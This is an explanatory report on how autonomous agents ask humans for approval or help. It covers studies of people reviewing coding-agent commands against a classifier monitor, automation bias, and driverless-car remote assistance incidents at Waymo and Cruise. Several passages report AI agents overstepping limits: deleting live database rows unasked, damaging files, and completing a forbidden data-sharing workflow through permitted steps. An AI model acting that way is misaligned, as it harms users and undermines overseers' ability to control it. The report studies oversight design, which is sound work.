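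The theorems also depend heavily on the mentor. In the work of Plaut and his co-authors, regret only compares the agent with the mentor, so an agent can have zero regret and still be dangerous. If the mentor has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe at each step, the mentor and an agent that copies them perfectly each have about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without one. Plaut and colleagues suggest in their 2024 paper that if no almost perfectly safe mentor exists for an application, it may be better to avoid that application.

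The mentor must also be present at every step and answer before the next one. A nurse who takes ten minutes to reach the bed is too slow for an agent that acts every five minutes. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies agents that have no mentor and decline to act in unfamiliar situations. These agents can still learn if some situations are familiar enough to explore safely, but they cannot explore safely if every situation is far from anything familiar. Declining to act must also be harmless, which it is not when the agent controls a pump that is already running.

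In all these models the mentor chooses the action, but many real agents propose an action and ask a person to approve it, which is a different task. Cohen and Hutter warn that people whose own actions would never lead to disaster may not recognise a series of actions that would. For example, a nurse who would never order a fatal dose might approve one that the agent proposes.

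## How well do people catch a danger when an agent asks them?

Before making its classifier the default in Claude Code, Anthropic measured how well people did the same job. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. The testers worked in a test environment and approved or rejected the agent's commands. Once in each session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

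The testers rejected the dangerous command 143 times out of 1,053, or 13.6%. The classifier, a second language model that reviews commands, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier's catch rate did not change with session length.

A weak reviewer can still help by catching what the classifier misses, but these testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands it missed. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

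The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so developers may read more carefully when their own database is at stake, and they know better which files matter. But developers may also be busier, and nobody is evaluating them. The published results don't include how often the testers rejected harmless commands, which matters because a person who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate. The classifier's 89% applies only to clearly dangerous commands. It did far worse in Yang and colleagues' test, where most of the limits were unstated.

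### Approval in everyday use

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, but most commands are harmless, so this rate alone does not prove that users are careless. If one command in 10,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.99%. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they do not accept everything by reflex. But people can reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so the 39% does not measure how often they catch dangerous plans.

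Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those that used the classifier. The sessions came only from accounts that allow Anthropic to use their data, and users chose whether to approve actions manually or use the classifier. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an engineer describes going back to manual approval for work on live infrastructure. If many users do this, the manual sessions include more of the dangerous work, which could explain part of the gap.

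Developers who review an agent's code carefully do not necessarily review its actions carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Among the rest, 67% did, a difference small enough to be chance. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who did not. Developers of safety-critical systems reported doing so more often than others for six of the seven kinds of action. These figures are the developers' own estimates. People who use agents heavily may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, but the link with knowing about incidents remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted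 for how often and how long people had used agents.

### When asking is not worth it

The earlier example assigned 2 points to a call to the nurse (c) and 500 to a death (L), which put the asking threshold, c / (dL), at 0.4% for a perfect reviewer. The threshold would rise to about 2.9% if the nurse's catch rate (d) were only 13.6%, and to 8% at the 5% catch rate that testers had after 50 prompts. Frequent questions therefore make later questions less valuable, because they lower the catch rate.

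The agent can also hold the dose. Suppose, as before, that holding is harmless and a safe increase is worth 6 points more. With a nurse who catches 13.6%, asking is better than holding only if the risk is below about 0.9%, and asking is better than raising the dose without asking only if the risk is above 2.9%. No risk meets both conditions, so the agent should never ask this nurse. It should raise the dose if the risk is below about 1.2% and hold it otherwise.

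More generally, if there is a harmless alternative and the possible loss is large, asking can be the best choice only when

d > c / b

where b is what the action gains if it is safe. Here c / b is 2 / 6, so the nurse must catch at least a third of the dangers. If a call cost only half a point, a catch rate of 8.3% would be enough. A nurse who examines the patient may do far better than a tester reading commands, but a hospital would have to measure this.

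### Attention and false alarms

Engineers knew long before language models that people are poor at watching for rare faults. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, cites studies showing that even highly motivated people can watch a display for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to do the monitoring, and then asked who would notice if the alarm stopped working. Making operators write down the readings does not solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without taking them in, and clicking "approve" on an agent's request takes even less thought.

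Bainbridge also described a deeper problem, which is that a company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working properly. If the computer considers more factors than a person can, and faster, the operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, observed how quickly attention fades. Thirty-six people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. Some faults caused an automatic check to fail, while hidden faults passed every check. People fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden faults. When they missed one, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Right after a task with a visible failure, they caught 12 of 24 hidden faults. When one correct task came in between, they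 caught 1 of 11. The second group is very small, but the difference remained after the researchers allowed for how hard each task was.

Nurses, by contrast, get too many signals. *Associations of alarm fatigue with occupational burnout and sleep quality* cites reports that device alarms can reach 1,000 in a single shift and that 85% to 99% of alarms in intensive care are false or clinically insignificant. In a twelve-hour shift, 1,000 alarms would mean one every 43 seconds. *Determining Factors of Alarm Fatigue among Nurses in Intensive Care Units* gives a figure of 150 to 400 alarms per patient per shift, of which only 5% to 13% lead to a clinical response.

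Estimates vary partly because a correct alarm may still need no response. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* describes one study in which 70.8% of alarms were valid and 15.3% were false. But a valid alarm may signal a brief dip in oxygen that corrects itself within seconds. Nurses who hear many such alarms become slower to respond to all alarms, an effect called *alarm fatigue*. An infusion agent that calls the nurse too often adds to this problem, and its important calls compete for attention with every other device on the ward.

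### Trust in the machine's answer

People who pay attention can still give too much weight to a machine's recommendation, a tendency called *automation bias*. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. These are the shares of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

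| Experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right after a bad suggestion. The researchers invented the suggestions, so the error rate does not describe any real product.

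According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an AI's explanations of its advice do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. The paper also describes a simulated diagnosis study with 223 health professionals, in which correct AI advice helped a great deal but wrong advice made them less accurate than no advice. An agent's request for approval has the same effect as advice if the person reading it takes it as a sign that the agent considers the action sensible.

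### The time it takes to take over

Some agents ask a person to take control rather than to approve an action. A car with conditional automation drives itself until it reaches a limit, then asks the driver to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on how long drivers take to do so. One analysis of 520 cases found an average of 2.72 seconds, with individual averages ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Data on 1,143 takeovers from four car manufacturers gave a shorter average of 1.14 seconds.

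A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers about 82 metres in 2.72 seconds and almost 600 metres in 19.79 seconds. Designing for the average driver would be dangerous because a substantial minority take much longer to take over. Liang and colleagues measure only the time until the driver first deliberately steers or brakes. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) points out that the safety of a takeover depends not only on its timing but also on how well the driver understands the situation.

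That understanding can take far longer than a few seconds to build. Bainbridge observed that operators who ran a plant by hand might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly can't prepare this way, and may also be out of practice.

Warning a driver earlier helps only up to a point. Drivers tend to overreact when they have too little time, but they may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues suggest that the car should predict how long the individual driver will need in the current situation and add a margin, though they say the idea needs further study.

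### Asking less often

Sending fewer prompts alone would leave most of the problem unsolved, because Anthropic's testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in their sessions. It could still help, since people get worse at catching dangers as prompts accumulate. Vorwerck reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions with the classifier than under the previous default.

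People who get fewer prompts can even make worse decisions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent. The agent proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. One group decided on every action. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

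The rules cut the number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9 per person. But the group with rules blocked only about 40% of the actions that went too far, 20.1 percentage points less than the group that decided on every action. People had chosen "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most of the decisions still came back to them. People had approved 133 of the 148 actions that wrongly went ahead. The two designs differed in several ways, so it is unclear why the group with rules blocked less, but people who had set their own rules may have felt already protected.

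Designers could instead ask people to approve a whole plan. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that this would work well, although Claude Code users do readily reject plans. In its experiment, 248 people used an older language-model agent on six tasks, three of which came with flawed plans. Depending on the task and the group, between 73% and 97% of people trusted the flawed plans. Letting people edit the plans did not improve their judgement overall. Their edits slightly improved the worst plan but made all three good plans worse.

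A good plan can also go wrong during execution. For example, an infusion plan such as "raise the dose if pain persists" could be reasonable at 8 p.m. but dangerous by 2 a.m. On one travel task, the plan was correct but the agent often chose the wrong itinerary. About 22% of attempts succeeded when people could intervene during the work, compared with about 5% when they could not.

### Showing what the action would do

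A reviewer can't catch a danger that the request doesn't reveal. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents damaging files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request was uninformative, usually because it showed a command without its effects. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for instance, looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in that file.

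Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested what happens when reviewers get more evidence. In one of their examples, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and the file name both look fine, and the problem is visible only in the earlier steps. A separate monitor recorded what the agent had done, so the evidence did not depend on the agent's own account. Eighty volunteers, 20 for each design, each judged six harmless requests and six that broke the user's limits:

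| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The action, the user's limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Organising the facts may have helped further, but that difference could be due to chance. When the danger depended on a chain of several steps, people with either of the last two designs still approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests. People also took about twice as long with the better designs as with the short description, and they rejected more harmless requests.

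Even with the short description, these reviewers caught 45% of the unsafe requests, more than three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. But half of the requests they saw were unsafe, and reviewing was their only task. The same design would probably do worse in everyday use, where dangers are rare and people are busy with something else.

Making evidence easier to read does not always improve people's decisions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a clearer display of an agent's work and tested it with 12 people. The participants found errors faster, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent's answer than people using the old display. In an earlier part of the research, people often justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the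 agent's process looked reasonable.

Showing concrete changes may work better than showing the process. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected line-by-line changes to the code were less likely to approve several risky kinds of action, including destructive commands, without close review. This is only a correlation, and careful people may do both. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that prompts should also show whether the user could recover from an action. That would help reviewers decide where to focus, but it has not been tested.

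### Planted dangers

Designers could keep reviewers alert by occasionally inserting a fake dangerous request, as Anthropic did in its experiment, and then telling them whether they caught it. None of these studies tests whether doing so regularly makes people better at reviewing an agent's actions.

Dissanayake and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. After three tasks, they showed people how their solutions had performed, including any hidden faults. People fixed 27.8% of hidden faults in the first round and 51.4% in the second. Practice could explain some of this increase, because there was no group without feedback. The sharp drop after a single correct task also suggests that one planted danger might keep people alert only briefly.

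Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting it. Telling reviewers immediately that a danger was planted might avoid this, but they might then assume that the next real danger is another test. Planted requests also take time and add to the number of prompts.

Planted errors have a more certain use in measuring the catch rate. If nurses caught 50 of 100 planted overdoses, the hospital could be fairly confident that the nurses' true catch rate under those conditions was between 40% and 60%. That is above the one-third minimum in the infusion example, so calling the nurse could be worthwhile. If they caught only 14, the agent would do better to hold the dose whenever it seriously doubted that the dose was safe.

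## What has happened when driverless cars ask for remote help?

The experiments on human reviewers mostly paired one agent with one person, and a wrong answer harmed nobody. Driverless taxis ask for help in live traffic, and thousands of cars share a few dozen helpers.

### How remote assistance works

*Remote assistance* is advice from a distant human to a vehicle that keeps control of its own driving. Suppose a removal van blocks a driverless taxi's lane. The taxi sends a request, and a human assistant looks at the scene and suggests a path around the van. The taxi compares the suggestion with what its sensors detect, then follows the path, rejects it or waits.

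Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, says that its assistants only answer requests and do not watch the cars continuously. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. A message typically took 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and an assistant in the United States, and 250 milliseconds if the assistant was abroad.

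That same month, Senator Edward Markey sent questions about remote assistance to seven companies. Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, replied in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) that if no assistant answers, the lorry should still be able to do something safe, such as pull off the freeway. Waymo wrote that its cars ask for help in ambiguous situations even when they could confidently proceed. An answer takes seconds, and in the vast majority of cases the car settles the question before one arrives. Because the cars rarely have to wait for an answer, they ask readily. But an answer that takes seconds comes too late to prevent a collision, so the car has to avoid collisions by itself.

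The replies, together with later correspondence that appears in the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, show how practice differs:

| Company | What an assistant can do | One-way delay in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest a path | 150 (US), 250 (abroad) |
| May Mobility | Approve the car's proposal or suggest another | 100–140, at worst 500 |
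| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another | 300 to the assistant, 80 back |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 |
| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest a path | At worst 333 |
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Not disclosed |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path, and drive the car as a last resort | Not disclosed |

Tesla's assistants can take over only when the car is moving at 2 miles an hour or less, and they cannot drive it faster than 10. Delay matters more for remote driving than for advice, because the person is steering from an out-of-date picture. Markey's office says a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car going 10 miles an hour moves about 1.3 metres in that time. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but says it has never used the tool outside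 training.

Engineers can also remove some of the reasons cars ask for help. In 2022, about 90% of Motional's requests concerned unusual stationary obstacles. After the company improved how its cars change lanes and avoid obstacles, that share fell to about 6%.

### The San Francisco power cut

On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes requested confirmation from a remote assistant before going, and so many did so at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion on streets where police were already directing traffic.

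In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith describes robotaxis that appeared to have stopped in intersections and live traffic lanes, with some blocking others. Waymo eventually paused the service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

Waymo has not published the number of requests, so this example of how such a backlog can form uses invented figures. Suppose 70 assistants each answer two requests a minute, or 140 in total, while 1,000 cars each reach a dark signal every two minutes and ask for confirmation at half of these signals. The cars then send 250 requests a minute, and the backlog grows by 110 a minute.

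The queue grows more slowly as more cars wait, because a waiting car does not reach another signal. It levels off when 560 cars are moving, since they send 140 requests a minute, which is as many as the assistants can answer. The other 440 cars are standing still, and each waits about three minutes for a reply. If the cars had requested help at one signal in four instead of one in two, they would have sent only 125 requests a minute, and no lasting backlog would have formed.

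On an ordinary day, the same 70 assistants could easily be enough. If 3,000 cars each sent one request an hour, the assistants would receive 50 a minute, mostly with unrelated causes, such as a van in one street and a fallen branch in another. A power cut gives every car in the area the same reason to request help at the same time. Planning staff numbers from the average day ignores this shared cause, just as multiplying the failure rates of two hospital devices ignores the power strip they share.

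Asking for help also causes more delay when remote assistants are busy, because each request holds up every car behind it in the queue. A car that takes this into account should ask about fewer small risks as the queue grows.

When many cars ask for help for the same reason, one answer can serve them all. For example, a person who knows that a whole district has lost power can tell every car there, instead of confirming each junction separately. Similarly, Waymo now gives its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross more decisively where the traffic lights are out. The company had introduced the confirmation requests early on, out of caution, when its fleet was much smaller. Removing a check lets through any mistakes it would have caught, and Waymo has not said how often an assistant's answer stopped a car from crossing when it shouldn't.

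Delays also depend on the order in which assistants answer requests. If one stationary robotaxi is blocking three others, answering it first frees all four, while answering one of the others first frees none. Smith speculates that driverless-car companies are bad at sorting and assigning requests when there are too many, which could add to the delays caused by the shortage of assistants. Smith also speculates that the cars may have been rejecting the advice they received. Zoox tries to prevent overload by monitoring how busy its assistants are and making fewer robotaxis available if necessary, though this does less for cars already in traffic.

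### The Austin school bus

At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were extended, which means drivers in Texas must stop. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then overtook the bus.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo that sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus, and then an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none hit anyone. The findings are preliminary, and the board has not said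 why the assistant answered "No".

The car was right to stop and ask, but ignoring the answer would have been better. The wording of the question may have contributed to the wrong answer. The car asked in one question whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. "No" would be correct if either part were false, so the car could not tell which part the assistant meant. The question also left out that the car would drive on if the answer was no. Asking "Are the stop arms out?" separately would have given the car an answer that it could compare directly with its camera images. No wording can prevent every careless answer, but the reviewers that Hossain and colleagues tested approved fewer unsafe requests when they could see the evidence and the combined effect of an action.

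The car also had its own evidence, since it had stopped before asking. Suppose its sensor data implied a 90% probability that the signals were active, or odds of 9 to 1, and that assistants answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. An assistant is then 19 times as likely to say "No" when the signals are off as when they are on, so a "No" lowers the odds to 9 to 19, a probability of about 32%. That risk is far too high for the car to drive past children. If a second assistant, answering independently, also said "No", the probability would fall to about 2.4%, which might still be too high.

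An agent can also give its own evidence too much weight, and there is no point in asking if it overrules every answer that disagrees with its own assessment. The right balance depends on how often the car and the assistants are each correct about that kind of question. A company could measure this by planting questions whose answers it already knows.

All seven companies say their cars do not blindly follow advice. Waymo's letter describes a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. This check works well for paths, because the car can detect an obstacle in its way, but it is less useful when the assistant gives the car a wrong fact. The road past the bus may have been clear, and the assistant's answer took away the car's reason for waiting.

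Waymo finished updating its software for school buses on 17 November 2025, two months before this incident. The car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has since found that most of the incidents it identified happened after that date. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update was adequate. If assistants' answers caused some of these incidents, recognising buses better would not have been enough to prevent them.

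Austin's school district counted 19 violations in the 2025 school year, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, notes that most reports come from Austin because its buses have cameras that record violations, so similar incidents elsewhere may have gone unnoticed. The district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school, but the company refused. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports Waymo's claim that it has received no citations since March. The NHTSA inquiry and the NTSB investigation were still open in November.

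### The Senate inquiry

Markey's office drew five conclusions from the companies' replies, the most important being that none of the seven would disclose how often assistants intervene. Waymo calls these figures trade secrets and argues that the number of requests is a poor measure of how well its cars drive, because the cars resolve most requests without an answer. That is a fair objection to the raw number, but Waymo also withheld the share of sessions that led a person to change the car's plan, which Markey had requested. Outsiders need that figure, and the assistants' error rate, to judge whether asking for help makes the cars safer.

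Two of the conclusions are that Waymo is the only one of the seven companies with remote assistants abroad, and the only one where a substantial share of them have no US driving licence. About half work in the Philippines and must hold a Philippine one. Waymo replies that it trains them in US road rules and gives the most complex tasks, such as responding to a collision, only to staff in the United States.

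The office also found that delays varied widely and that no federal standard limits them. Waymo says that physical distance matters much less than the network, and cites as evidence that its two American centres are more than 1,000 miles apart but have the same delay. The office points out that Waymo's delay is two thirds longer from centres abroad than from those within the country.

The office cites the Austin case in its fifth conclusion, which is that the companies' assurances about rejecting dangerous advice are open to doubt. The case is better evidence for that conclusion than for concerns about staffing abroad or delay, which explain little of what happened. The assistant was in Michigan, and the bus was standing still with its stop arms out, so a picture a quarter of a second old would have looked much the same.

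### Closed lanes and police signals

Remote assistance only works if the car detects that it needs help. In May 2026, Waymo paused freeway rides because its cars had been driving into road works. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) says that a recall report in June described more than a dozen such incidents. Some of the cars had passed signs saying that the ramp was closed, according to *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* (CBS News). Waymo resumed the rides later in the year, but its cars had eleven more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that none led to a collision or injury.

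On 5 November, three Waymos drove into a closed section of Route 101 near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to overtake a rolling roadblock on Interstate 280, in which police cars weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to hold back traffic. The Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. Hogan recalls in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that his own first rolling roadblock confused him. He had no rule for the situation, but he sensed what the police wanted, so he slowed down and stayed behind them.

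No request for help appears in these accounts. Even if the cars had asked, an answer would have been less useful than it was beside the school bus. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 150 metres during a five-second exchange, and stopping on a freeway to wait for a reply is itself dangerous.

In another case, the car had a human instruction but apparently lost track of it. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo was following an officer's directions at a junction when something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. An instruction to stop still applies when a lorry hides the officer who gave it, so an agent needs to keep a record of the last instruction it received and what would cancel it. The agent in *The Memory Trap* made the opposite mistake by treating permission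 to delete one file as a lasting preference.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that the ban covers passenger service and driverless testing. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every area that had them, including Phoenix and Miami, where the ban does not apply. It still carries passengers on ordinary streets and tests on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel.

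On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, each apparently covering its entire fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerned junctions where police direct traffic, for which Waymo had finished a software update on 6 November. The other concerned closed freeway lanes. At the end of the month, Waymo was still working on a remedy for that problem and was keeping the cars off freeways. Rivers compares this with Waymo's recall over flooded roads earlier in the year, when it also restricted the cars. Such restrictions protect people even when a car is wrongly confident, because they don't depend on the car asking for help or on anyone answering correctly. California wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to road works, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lifts the ban, and it has set no date for a decision.

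## What should an agent do when nobody answers or the human is wrong?

An agent that has asked for help must act while it waits, and it needs a plan, which engineers call a *fallback*, in case no answer comes. The answer can also be wrong, as it was beside the school bus in Austin, so designers have to decide in advance who prevails when the agent and the human disagree.

### Choosing a fallback

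A designer starts by listing the safe states the agent could reach. For each one, the designer estimates how long it takes to get there, how dangerous the way there is, and how dangerous it is to stay there until help arrives. Suppose a driverless car's main computer begins to fail on a fast road, and help is 20 minutes away. With invented figures, the list might look like this:

| Fallback | Time to reach it | Serious crashes on the way, per 10,000 uses | Serious crashes while waiting, per 10,000 uses | Total |
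|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | 5 seconds | 1 | 100 | 101 |
| Stop on the shoulder | 20 seconds | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Drive to the next exit and park | 3 minutes | 50 | 0 | 50 |

Stopping on the shoulder is the best choice here. If help were one minute away, waiting would be a twentieth as dangerous, and stopping in the lane would be almost as good as stopping on the shoulder (6 against 5.5). If the steering had failed, stopping in the lane would be the only option.

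Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, ranked its fallbacks by how much of the car still worked. Cruise (2024) described five levels in a filing with California's utilities regulator. A car with a trivial fault finished its shift, and one with a fault in a safety system drove back to its depot. A car with a worse fault pulled over. If part of the main driving system failed, the car slowed down while avoiding places such as junctions, and if all of it failed, the car stopped in its lane.

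The time a fallback takes also limits how long the agent can wait for an answer. If a car is 12 seconds from a hazard and needs 4 seconds to stop, it can wait 8 seconds for a remote assistant before it must brake. Motional's cars typically avoid this deadline by stopping before they ask for help. According to Motional's reply to Senator Markey, a car that loses its connection during a request moves to a safe position, or stays in one if it is already there. If the assistant cannot solve the problem, the car stays where it is and the company may send someone to it.

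A lift or a taxi can usually stop safely when something breaks, and engineers call such a system *fail-safe*. An aircraft in flight or a ventilator must be *fail-operational*, meaning it keeps working after a fault. A patient who cannot breathe alone may suffer brain damage within minutes if the ventilator stops, so the machine has a battery, and staff keep a hand-squeezed bag near the bed. An aircraft carries backup controls, as in the Simplex architecture, but it can stop safely only on a runway, which may be an hour away. Aviation rules therefore restrict the route in advance. A twin-engine airliner must normally stay close enough to a suitable airport to reach it within 60 minutes on one engine, unless the regulator has approved a longer limit.

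### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise taxi. The taxi braked late, hit her at 18.6 miles an hour, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, traced this second movement to two errors. The taxi's software chose its response partly based on where the impact was. It would have made an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but after this kind of side collision it moved to the outermost lane. Just before the impact, the laser sensors that the software relied on detected only the woman's raised leg, so the software placed her at the side of the car. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but its map misplaced the edge of that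 lane, so it tried to move over. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault. In the terms of ISO 21448, this was a functional insufficiency.

The taxi stopped only because her body was holding back one of its wheels, and the mismatch between the wheels triggered a fallback for a damaged car. Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the taxi might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs the whole time, but the software did not recognise what they were.

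Koopman points out that a "minimal risk condition" is only a stable stop and doesn't necessarily minimize risk. He recommends that after a collision, a car should stay still until it has located every nearby person, including anyone underneath it, and should wait briefly for remote assistance. Cruise's remote assistants connected within five seconds of the impact. They had seen the woman on the bonnet and could hear the bumps, but the taxi was already moving.

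Cruise had a reason to keep its cars moving. The city had criticised it for cars that stopped and blocked traffic, and Koopman suggests that this may have influenced the design. But driving with someone under the car is far more dangerous than blocking a lane. Suppose that blocking a lane for one minute causes a serious injury one time in 10,000. Pulling over at once is then worthwhile only if the chance that someone is under the car is lower than that. Cruise's software treated any object that was not a vehicle as a possible person when it chose its response, so there were no grounds for assuming the chance was that low.

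### When the machine should prevail

The Cruise taxi moved before a human could help, whereas the *automatic ground-collision avoidance system* (Auto GCAS) in some fighter aircraft waits until the pilot has almost no time left to act. Pilots can faint in hard turns, lose track of which way is up, or concentrate on a target for too long. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, flying a controllable aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of pilot deaths in the F-16. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity, though the pilot can override it.

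Suppose a jet is diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second, so it loses 100 metres of height each second. It loses about 100 metres while rolling level, which takes about a second, and about another 140 while pulling up. The system therefore has to act at about 240 metres above flat ground, plus a margin. If the dive starts at 1,000 metres, the pilot has more than seven seconds to pull up first.

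A version for larger aircraft, described in *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests (Project Have ESCAPE)*, calculates three or five escape paths. It acts only when none of them is still clear by a set time margin, and then flies the path that would take longest to reach the ground. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) similarly considers an intervention too early unless at least one control has to go to its limit.

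*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* ranks preventing needless interventions above saving the aircraft, because pilots may switch off a system that intervenes needlessly, and it then can't save them. Waiting to intervene also removes most of the conflict over authority, since a pilot may have a good reason to keep diving at 1,000 metres, but almost any conscious pilot would want to pull up at 240 metres.

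Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Both counts appear to be several years old. Both organisations helped develop the system, but their counts are fairly credible because a pilot who has not reacted by the last moment was probably not going to. Aviation Week reports that the US Navy will start fitting the system to two of its jets, and on 2 December 2026 Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* reported an Israeli contract for F-16s.

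Small private aircraft also fly into the ground, even when they have a system that warns the pilot. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) proposes connecting collision avoidance to these aircraft's existing autopilots. An experimental version rarely intervened unnecessarily in 61 hours of flying, but that is too little time to reveal rare errors.

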